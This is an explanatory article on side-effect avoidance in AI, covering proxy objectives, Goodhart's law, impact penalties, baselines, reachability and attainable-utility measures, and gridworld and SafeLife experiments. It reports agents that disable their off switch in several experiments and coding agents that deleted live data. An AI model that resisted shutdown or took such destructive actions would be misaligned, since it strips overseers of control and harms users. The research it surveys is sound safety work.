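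For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could reach millions or billions of terabytes. With less extreme inputs of V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. This is only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be far higher, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real system. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes, but argue that doing so would not lower the requirement much for the coding agent.

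It is also unclear how closely real systems resemble these optimisers. Rohin Shah, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, praised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formalisation but doubted that a maximiser of expected utility is a good model of AI systems by default. Developers often train a system and then freeze it before release, so it may not be explicitly optimising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open the question of when such frozen systems are safe.

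Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and statistical work on it offers another way to estimate the danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs greatly from the true goal. If large discrepancies are common enough, the highest scores can come mostly from error, and further optimisation becomes useless or harmful. Their analysis assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both are rare. Developers should therefore examine the cases where the measure gives its highest scores, because good agreement on average may hide large errors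 there.

A small error in the objective can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy objective wrongly rewards an intermediate stage. Suppose the real goal is worth 100 points but an agent can reach it only once in 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy gives 5 points per step for staying at the intermediate stage, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal.

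### Changing the objective as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that several remedies work in their model. One is to make the robot hold every omitted feature constant, which impact penalties try to approximate. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain. In the example, the robot would stop at (8, 2). One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that holding features constant can itself be harmful. If the objective omits the height of a growing tree, for example, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back.

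Another remedy is to replace the proxy regularly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from spending one more unit of the shared resource on it. At (8, 2), the sensitivity of x is 1/8 and that of y is 1/2. If the person gives the robot a proxy that counts only y, the robot moves budget from x to y, and utility rises to 3.22 at (5, 5), the best possible result. The person must intervene again at that point, or the robot will continue to (2, 8), where utility is back to 2.77 and still falling.

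In general, a proxy that covers the most sensitive features guarantees improvement for small changes, as long as the robot does not waste resources. Without that assumption, the robot might destroy a large amount of y for a tiny gain in x, and the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective. At PocketOS, even an hourly review of the agent's objective would have come too late.

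Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. The person repeatedly chooses a proxy covering only the most and least sensitive features, while the robot holds the others constant. In their model, this eventually leads to the best possible state.

A reviewer objected that working out the sensitivities requires knowing the person's true utility, which the person could then simply give to the robot. In their reply, also published by NeurIPS, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell agreed that their remedies are not easy to implement. Still, people can often notice a shortage they would never have predicted. Aunt Agatha might not have listed fresh air among the things she values, but she would have complained once the room became stuffy.

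### How people complete their contracts

Employers also have to give instructions that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot's reward function with an employment contract. Economists and lawyers have long known that contracts are almost always incomplete, because people cannot foresee everything, drafting costs money and courts cannot verify some facts. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a question open until they know more. Designers of reward functions face similar limits, so the paper treats omissions as routine and largely unavoidable.

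They imagine hiring a person to carry boxes under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases. When a vase is in her path, she walks around it. Courts and social norms add implied terms to the contract, so if she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. She can also recognise exceptions. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to the patients. A fixed penalty for breaking vases would miss these distinctions.

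Contract economics also supports weaker incentives in some cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the argument that schools should pay teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding them for test scores, because a bonus would draw effort away from teaching that is harder to measure. Similarly, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed if its designers can't reliably measure its courtesy to other drivers.

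To avoid the vase as the human mover does, a machine needs a source for the missing term and an incentive to comply with it. Norms that a model has learned from human text might supply the term. Fines and the threat of dismissal are hard to apply to a robot, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a penalty that would serve the function of guilt, subtracting reward whenever the robot predicts that the community would judge an action wrongful. But the prediction then becomes part of the proxy, and a capable optimiser may exploit anything it misses.

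Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the comparison to large language models. They suggest possible ways to fill the gaps, including collections of social norms, written principles that a model uses to judge its own answers, and outside oversight. They also want the people affected to help shape a model's objectives after its initial training. Their position paper deliberately leaves the technical details to later work.

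Getting a system to follow a requirement may be harder than stating it. The Replit agent deleted live data even though, according to its user, he had explicitly stated the crucial requirement.

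## Penalising impact: choosing what to compare with and how to measure change

An impact penalty takes away points for change itself, so designers need not list everything a robot should leave alone. Most proposals share a form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write roughly like this:

reward for a step = task reward − β × d(s, s′)

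Here s is the state of the world after the step, and s′ is the baseline state the designer compares it with. The deviation measure d turns the difference into a number, and the weight β determines how many points the system loses for it.

Subtracting points is more flexible than forbidding change. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that can walk around a vase with a robot that has to make an omelette. A rule against irreversible actions would protect the vase, but it would also forbid breaking eggs, however large the reward for the omelette. Suppose instead that breaking either the vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.5 and β is 5, giving a penalty of 2.5 points. The parcel robot saves only 2 points by breaking the vase, so it goes around, while a cooking robot that earns 10 points for an omelette still breaks the eggs.

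The example depends on a well-chosen β, which is hard to find in practice. It also depends on the baseline and the deviation measure, and a poor choice of either can make a robot behave worse than it would with no penalty.

### Armstrong and Levinstein's low-impact AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed an early version of the impact penalty for an AI far more powerful than a parcel robot. They worry about goals such as filtering spam, which a powerful enough AI could achieve by shutting down the internet. Their AI maximises U = u − μR, where u is its score on the task, R is its impact and μ is the weight given to impact. They cap u but not R, because otherwise the AI might accept an enormous impact in exchange for an even larger gain on its task.

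Their baseline is the world in which nobody managed to turn the AI on. To make the comparison meaningful, they want that world to have a small chance of being the real one. For example, the start signal could travel along a wire through an unstable gas that very rarely blocks it. The AI then estimates how likely various futures are if the signal got through and if it didn't.

Comparing the two worlds atom by atom would be useless, because any event at all moves some atoms and the differences spread. Armstrong and Levinstein instead describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their formulas for R is the largest change in the probability of any combination of these facts:

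R = max |P(facts, if the AI is on) − P(facts, if the AI is off)|

Suppose the only fact considered is whether the Shanghai exchange closes higher on a certain day. If the probability is 52 per cent with the AI off and 53 per cent with it on, R is 0.01. If the AI plans to take over the exchange and push the probability to 99 per cent, R is 0.47. The AI uses only its own estimates, so nobody has to measure the facts. The hope is that the AI cannot gain much power without affecting some of the facts.

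Measuring impact with probabilities also avoids penalising effects that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The AI serves apricots instead of biscuits, which is part of why the voter picks the other candidate, who wins. The effect is large, but the AI could not have predicted it, so its estimates hardly change and R stays small.

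It is less clear how such an AI could be useful. News that it had done anything might affect economic policy or later AI research, so the penalty may rule out every action. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting the AI's message from the penalty, but the message could then be as dangerous as one from an AI with no penalty.

In another thought experiment, two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes that the other is switched off. Under that assumption the laser will miss anyway, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs give their coordinates and the laser hits the asteroid. This stops working if the AIs are robots that can see each other.

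The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It also leaves some serious problems open. The AI calculates R itself, so a change to its own estimating software could change the penalty. Many low-impact AIs might also have a large impact together.

### Three baselines and the behaviour they encourage

Later researchers tried simpler penalties in simulated worlds small enough for a program to calculate everything. Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor belt to show how a baseline can go wrong. In a simplified version, an object sits on the last square of the belt and a run lasts 10 steps. If the robot does nothing, the object reaches the end of the belt in the first step, and a waiting customer eats it if it is a dish of sushi, or it falls and breaks if it is a vase.

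The robot earns 20 points for taking the vase off the belt and nothing for taking the sushi. If it puts the vase back in the second step, the vase breaks in the third. The deviation is 1 after any step at which the object is whole in only one of the two states, and β is 1.

| Baseline | Leave the sushi | Take the sushi | Rescue the vase | Rescue it, then put it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −10 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
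| Inaction from the start | 0 | −10 | 10 | 18 |
| Inaction from the previous step | 0 | −1 | 19 | 19 |
| The same, with looking ahead | 0 | −1 | 19 | 18 |

Weld and Etzioni's constraints used the starting state as the baseline, which suits a world where only the agent changes anything, as their planner assumed. In a restaurant, however, the customer changes things too. When she eats sushi that was there at the start, the robot loses a point for every step afterwards, so it does better by taking her food away. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The same baseline would also penalise the robot when the hands of a clock moved.

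The second baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats her sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to stop her. But the vase also breaks in that world, so the robot loses a point for every step the vase is whole. It collects its 20 points for the rescue, then puts the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, where the agent undoes the good its task achieved in order to return to the baseline.

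*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that removes this incentive. It compares the result of the robot's latest action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. The robot is penalised once for rescuing the vase and is not penalised for keeping it safe afterwards.

On its own, though, this comparison misses delayed effects. When the robot puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still whole, so the deviation is 0. The vase breaks one step later, but it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing in that step. The robot therefore scores 19 whether it keeps the vase or destroys it. The usual remedy is to predict, with a model, what will happen from each of the two states if the robot does nothing more. The penalty is then based on the difference between the predictions, and the robot loses a second point for putting the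 vase back.

Even with looking ahead, the robot may have no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that must open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. With looking ahead, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away and has no incentive to save the vase.

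If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent stays at home and the vase stays whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door. The 2020 paper recommends this baseline, even though it brings back offsetting. Closing the door is also offsetting, since it undoes the agent's earlier action, but it is desirable because the draught was not part of the task. In the belt example, offsetting would undo the rescue of the vase, which was part of the task.

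Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the task reward should reflect this difference. If the robot on the belt earned 2 points for each step the vase was whole, instead of 20 points at once, keeping it would score 20 − 10 = 10 and putting it back would score 4 − 2 = 2. They argue that it is reasonable to expect designers to say what the task is meant to achieve, even if they can't list everything to avoid. That seems right for a vase rescue, but it means the penalty is safe only alongside a carefully written reward.

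Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something different about how the world comes to suit people's goals. The starting state is the right comparison if the world is already well arranged. Inaction from the start assumes that other people and processes will arrange it well if the agent does nothing. Inaction from the previous step allows for people who keep adjusting to what the agent does, which probably best describes a parcel robot's situation in a busy office. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the previous-step baseline because it penalises each action once and never penalises inaction.

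"Doing nothing" is hard to define outside a simulation. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. With inaction as the baseline, the car would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee over its passengers, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a baseline such as following the road, but they don't know how to define one that suits every task. Another possible baseline is an agent that hands every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Kosoy to judge agents against this baseline, though the proposal compares performance and not impact.

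Random events add another difficulty. Suppose a person who walks into a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The robot should not interfere on that occasion, and it should not break the vase itself on the other nine. It cannot work out from an average over all ten which occasion it is facing. A simulation can replay the same random events with the robot idle, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

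### Measuring how much has changed

The simplest deviation measure counts the features of the world that differ from the baseline, so a wheel mark on the floor counts as much as a broken vase. Counting more features doesn't help much, because every action affects almost everything very slightly. The article *low impact* points out that even a twitch of the thumb has a minute gravitational effect on atoms across the galaxy. If every action receives the maximum penalty, the penalty cannot influence which action the agent chooses.

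Distance is also symmetric, so a robot that breaks a safe vase ends up as far from its baseline as a robot that saves a doomed one. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, notes that breaking the vase is clearly worse. She and others tried to capture why by developing measures based on what the agent can still do afterwards.

#### Unreachability

If the robot can easily restore the baseline state, it has probably done little harm. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount, a number such as 0.99. The *unreachability* measure is then

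d(s, s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

With γ = 0.99, a baseline state 10 steps away has a reachability of 0.99^10, or about 0.90, so the deviation is about 0.10. A robot that has broken the vase can never return to a state where the vase is intact, so the deviation is 1. If γ is 1, the deviation is 0 for anything the robot can undo, however long that would take.

One irreversible action produces the maximum deviation, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred. Krakovna describes this as a "what the hell effect". It matters most when the task requires an irreversible action. For example, a robot cook that has cracked an egg gets no extra penalty for setting fire to the kitchen.

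#### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues replaced the single baseline state with every state that the agent might want to reach. *Relative reachability* is the average loss of reachability across all of them:

d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. For each state, the formula measures how much harder it is to reach from the agent's current state than from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as 0.

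Suppose the parcel robot can be in 12 positions and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes 24 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 24, since it can break the vase later. After breaking it, the robot can reach only the 12 states with a broken vase. With γ = 1, the reachability of each of the other 12 falls from 1 to 0, so the deviation is 12/24 = 0.5.

If the penalty applies once, the direct route scores 6 − 0.5β and the detour still scores 4, so the detour is better only if β is above 4. At β = 5, the direct route scores 3.5. The threshold is lower when the baseline is inaction from the start, because the penalty then applies at every step while the vase stays broken. If the robot breaks it on the second of its 4 steps, the direct route scores 6 − 1.5β, and the detour is better for any β above 1.33.

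The penalty now grows with each additional piece of damage, but by less each time. In an example with two vases from Krakovna and colleagues, breaking one gives a deviation of 0.5. Breaking both leaves a quarter of the states reachable, so the deviation is 0.75. By the same formula, a third vase would add 0.125 and a tenth about 0.001. A robot that has already broken nine vases therefore has very little reason to avoid breaking the tenth.

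The measure also does not account for what things are worth. A paper cup and a family heirloom each have one whole state and one broken state, so breaking either produces the same deviation. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps using human feedback. That would make the measure more useful, but people would again have to tell the system what they care about.

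#### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure change by its effect on goals. They give the agent a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, extra goals that it does not pursue but should remain able to pursue. For each goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward that the agent could still expect for that goal after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The penalty adds up how far the action changes these amounts compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

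penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent's reward is then the task reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where λ is the weight. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so the size of the penalty doesn't depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues call the method *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP.

Suppose that the parcel robot has three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Attainable after waiting | Attainable after breaking the vase |
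|---|---|---|
| Stand by the window | 8 | 8 |
| Put flowers in the vase | 5 | 0 |
| Stay near the charger | 7 | 7 |

The penalty is 5 and the scale is 20, so breaking the vase lowers the agent's reward by 0.25λ. The designer happened to include a goal that involves the vase, but Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary reward functions at random and found that these still kept the agent from damaging things it should have left intact. Their explanation is that many goals depend on the same resources. Damaging a factory's equipment, for example, makes it harder to produce many different goods, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the correct one.

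Relative reachability is roughly the special case of AUP in which every state is an auxiliary goal. It requires the agent to work out how to get from each state to every other, whereas AUP needs only as many goals as the designer supplies.

AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability ignores gains. Turner and colleagues are concerned with an agent whose operators are about to switch it off. Disabling the off switch would let the agent achieve far more than it could while switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not apply. A penalty for all changes in ability discourages the agent from disabling the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues note that such a penalty can also discourage useful improvements to the world.

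A single-step comparison can also understate delayed effects. For example, an auxiliary goal might give 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with γ = 0.996. Disabling the off-switch makes 250 points attainable. Waiting one step makes 249 attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and being off is about 250. To detect that difference, the agent needs a model that predicts what will happen if it keeps waiting.

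#### The future-task reward

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method starts from a reason for caring about side effects at all, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. If it breaks the vase while delivering a parcel, it cannot later put flowers in it. So the agent receives a bonus for the tasks it could still do:

bonus(s) = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

Here F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is γ^N for a task that would take N steps from state s. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. The designer doesn't have to know the real future tasks. In the paper, each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and all tasks are equally likely.

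If returning to the starting state were the only future task, the bonus would reward reversibility. With many tasks, the bonus falls further as the agent does more damage. But a plain bonus also encourages the agent to interfere, for example by stopping a customer from eating her sushi, because eating it prevents every future task that involves the sushi.

The remedy is to imagine a second agent that starts from the state the world would be in if the real agent had done nothing since the start. The real agent gets credit for a task only when both agents have finished it. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs m, the credit is γ^max(n, m). With γ = 0.99, if putting flowers in the vase takes each agent 20 steps, the credit is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. If the real agent breaks the vase, the credit falls to 0. In the restaurant example, the sushi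 is already gone in the imaginary agent's world, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

This gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline, provided the environment is deterministic. The 2020 paper also gives a checkable definition of interference. An auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could earn more of that reward by departing from the baseline policy. The paper proves that the corrected bonus never creates such an incentive in deterministic environments.

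### Which combinations failed in the gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their combinations of baseline and measure in three *gridworlds*, simulated worlds of a few squares in which the agent moves one square at a time. The sushi world tests for interference and the vase world for offsetting. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner and gets it stuck there permanently, while a slightly longer route pushes it sideways to where the agent can still move it.

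An agent with no penalty behaved well most of the time in the sushi and vase worlds but always failed in the box world. The sushi and vase worlds therefore mainly test for bad behaviour that a penalty can introduce. The table lists the worlds in which each combination failed.

| Measure | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | box | box; also vase if discounted | box |
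| Relative reachability | sushi | vase in three of four versions | none |
| Attainable utility | sushi | vase in one version, mixed results in the other | none |

The unreachability measure failed with the box because moving the box in any direction is slightly irreversible. The agent can push the box back only from the far side, so the agent and the box can never both return to where they began. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one. The measure succeeded in the sushi world even with the starting-state baseline, but this is weak evidence in its favour. The starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty had no effect on the agent's behaviour.

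One version of relative reachability, with γ = 1 and a penalty only for losses of reachability, avoided offsetting when the baseline was inaction from the start. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off was reversible and incurred no penalty to offset.

Krakovna and colleagues gave the penalties an advantage by choosing β with a hidden score, which recorded whether the agent had behaved as its designers wanted. They tried eight values of β for each penalty in each world and kept the one that scored best. A designer who had such a score for a real robot could train the robot on it instead of using a penalty. The experiments therefore show that a suitable β exists for some combinations in these worlds, and that none of the eight values works for the others.

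Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds. In four of them, the agent had to reach its goal without, depending on the world, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling its off switch or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without then putting it back. AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals, inaction from the previous step as its baseline and a model that looked nine steps ahead. The other versions of AUP each changed one of these choices.

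| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP with no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
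| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

AUP's perfect record does not show that attainable utility is a better measure than reachability, because the relative reachability agent in this test also used inaction from the start as its baseline and counted only losses. The versions of AUP with those features failed in the same worlds. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five if it uses AUP's baseline and also penalises gains. More surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the crate out of the corner in the crate world, so even goals unrelated to crates carried useful information.

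The two sets of experiments gave different results for the off switch. With the starting state as the baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' agents left the switch alone under every penalty tried, but Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it unless they raised the weight. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each world, which may explain the difference. Both groups found that agents penalised only for losses could disable the switch when the baseline was inaction from the start.

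In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task bonus on the sushi and box worlds, on a world with a vase in the agent's path, and on two puzzles in which the agent collects coins from among movable boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the agent must take some irreversible actions while still avoiding trapping boxes against the walls. The table gives the average number of interferences per run for the sushi world and the average number of side effects per run for the others.

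| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility agent avoided the vase, but when a task required an irreversible action, it did no better than an agent with no extra reward. The exact future-task method avoided every side effect that the researchers had built in, but the computer ran out of memory in the puzzle with three boxes. A small neural network could estimate the bonus there, but the agent then trapped about one of the three boxes per run. Moving to a furnished office would be a much larger step than going from two boxes to three.

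### Reversibility in agents that use software tools

Researchers now also study harmful changes made by language models that act through software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that this work has mostly looked for such changes when evaluating a model, whereas work in reinforcement learning penalised them during training.

The two design choices still appear in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats an agent's actions as risks to insure. It calls an action side-effect-bearing if the action changes the likely state of some listed outside system, such as a database or a financial ledger, compared with doing nothing, and the agent cannot reverse the change freely and at once. The baseline is therefore inaction for one step, and the test of deviation resembles unreachability. Unlike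 relative reachability, the definition covers only listed systems.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those that can be undone exactly, those that can be repaired only at a loss, and those that cannot be repaired at all. If the user changes the instructions halfway through, actions in the last two classes cause losses that a better model or prompt cannot remove. This follows from how the paper defines the classes, but it means developers can reduce the losses only by changing the tools or the workflow, for example by adding an undo command or leaving irreversible steps until last.

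*POLAR* (2026) turns such classes into a score between 0 and 1. A tool call with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, and one whose effects can only be compensated for loses part of it. A call scores 0 if it uses something up irreversibly or has effects outside the system. The score is more detailed than a yes-or-no label, but it measures how far someone can undo an action, not how much is at stake. Permanently deleting a scratch file or a customer database would score 0 in both cases.

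## Setting the size of the penalty and testing whether it works

However a designer measures change, they must also choose a weight, which sets how many points the agent loses for a given amount of change. Krakovna and colleagues chose their weights using a hidden score that showed whether the agent had behaved well. A designer without such a score can start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does its task. Turner and colleagues suggest this because it reduces the risk of releasing an agent that is not cautious enough.

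### Lowering the weight until the robot works

The parcel robot can always stay where it is and score 0. Even a careful delivery changes something, so suppose the detour counts as a deviation of 0.2 and the direct route as 0.35. The detour then scores 4 − 0.2β and the direct route 6 − 0.35β.

| Weight β | Stay | Detour | Direct | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −6 | −11.5 | stays |
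| 25 | 0 | −1 | −2.75 | stays |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | takes the detour |
| 12.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.63 | breaks the vase |

The robot takes the detour only if the weight is between about 13.3 and 20. A designer who starts at 50 and keeps halving the weight will try 25 and then 12.5, which misses that range. The robot will do nothing useful at 50 or 25, and at 12.5 it will break a vase. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that any fixed step size may skip it.

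Smaller steps would solve the problem here, but sometimes no safe weight exists. If the direct route counted as a deviation of only 0.25, the robot would stay put at any weight above 24 and break the vase at any weight below 24. The designer would then need a better measure of change.

Each trial can also cause the harm the penalty is meant to prevent, so it makes sense to search for the weight in simulation. That works only if the weight found there also suits the robot in the real building.

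### Why a weight may not carry over

The right weight for the penalty depends on the units of the task reward. Turner and colleagues prove that if a designer multiplies the task reward by some number, they must multiply the weight by the same number to leave the best policy unchanged. At a weight of 15, the parcel robot takes the detour. If its owner doubles every score, to 20 points for a delivery and −2 for a step, but keeps the weight at 15, the detour scores 5 and the direct route scores 6.75, so the robot takes the direct route and breaks the vase.

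Turner and colleagues' gridworlds also needed different weights. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the run, after which the agent could earn nothing more for its auxiliary goals. The scaled penalty for finishing therefore equaled the full weight, and no agent with a weight above 1 finished. But in the world with the off switch, the version of the agent without a predictive model left the switch alone only at weights above 1. No single weight could keep that agent away from the switch and also let it reach the goal in the other worlds.

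The right penalty weight also depends on the agent's abilities. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent with a powerful physics engine can foresee many more consequences of its actions than a simpler agent can. In a chaotic environment, merely moving around might change the weather, so the more capable agent would face a large penalty for ordinary movement. A weight that suited the simpler agent could stop the more capable one from acting at all. Lowering the weight would let it move again, but if the measure doesn't distinguish a slight change in the weather from a hurricane, the lower weight would also reduce the penalty for causing a hurricane.

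Looking ahead can also exaggerate the penalty, because the prediction usually assumes that the agent takes no further action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent considering a jump, where the prediction cannot include the landing. They would prefer a prediction based on what the agent will actually do next.

People may find it easier to say how much disruption they will accept (a limit on impact) than how many points to deduct for each unit of disruption (a weight). Lindner and colleagues note that a weight often corresponds to a limit, in that maximising reward minus the penalty gives the same behaviour as maximising reward without exceeding the limit. People setting a limit still need a measure whose units mean something to them.

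### The SafeLife test

The gridworlds described so far have at most a few dozen squares. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a much larger benchmark for research on side effects. They wrote in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that impact measures such as attainable utility preservation (AUP) needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried AUP on four SafeLife tasks.

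SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. Cells next to the agent stop changing, so the agent can disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile green patterns that do not affect the reward.

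To score side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of a run with where they would have been if the world had developed without the agent. The score is the least total movement needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

SafeLife has billions of possible states, which made it impractical to learn random auxiliary goals of the kind used in the small gridworlds. Turner and colleagues instead trained the agent in three stages:

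1. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while the researchers collected what it saw. They used these images to train a neural network that compresses each view into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward.
2. For a million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations.
3. For another 3.9 million steps, it learned the real task, with a penalty for actions that changed how much auxiliary reward it could obtain.

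In the third stage, the researchers gradually raised the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 instead of starting high. An agent that is still learning may respond to a large penalty by doing nothing and never learn the task. They chose their settings on the easiest building task and kept the same final weight for the other three. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained with the same algorithm but no penalty.

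| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, few green patterns | higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for a penalty that includes no information about green cells. But the largest reduction came on the task the researchers had used to choose their settings. This may mean that the weight did not carry over well, although the tasks differ in other ways too. When the researchers ran more trials on the first task with the same settings, the agent caused just over half as many side effects as the unpenalised agent, rather than 28 per cent as many. They say performance seemed sensitive to which random grids the agent trained on.

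The researchers also trained an agent with a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On two tasks where nothing changes unless the agent acts, this agent caused fewer side effects than AUP but earned less reward. On the task with random yellow cells, it wandered and usually earned no reward. The AUP agent could move a crate and put it back with little penalty, while the simpler penalty discouraged moving the crate in the first place.

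A single auxiliary goal was enough, which surprised the researchers. They suspect this is because damage, as in the gridworlds, reduces how well the agent can achieve many different goals. Four or eight goals worked worse than one, and the researchers could not fully explain why. The penalty may also have helped the agent learn the task, since the penalized agent sometimes earned more reward than the agent without a penalty.

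The usable range of weights was fairly narrow. In tests on the first task, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than 0.1 did, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The main results come from the grids the agents had trained on. When every run used a new grid, side effects increased, but even the worst version of AUP caused fewer than the agent without a penalty. AUP doesn't protect against accidents during training, because the agent has to make mistakes before it learns to avoid them.

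### Penalties for language-model agents

Few researchers have tried impact penalties on language models that act through software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes systems that instead restrict such agents from outside. For example, Progent gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP for these agents. The main agent proposes several actions and scores each one by its own preferences. Several overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple checks, then score the same actions for qualities such as safety or staying within scope. The penalty adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for a cautious default, such as doing nothing. The overseers' scores replace AUP's auxiliary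 goals, so nobody has to calculate what the agent could achieve in the future.

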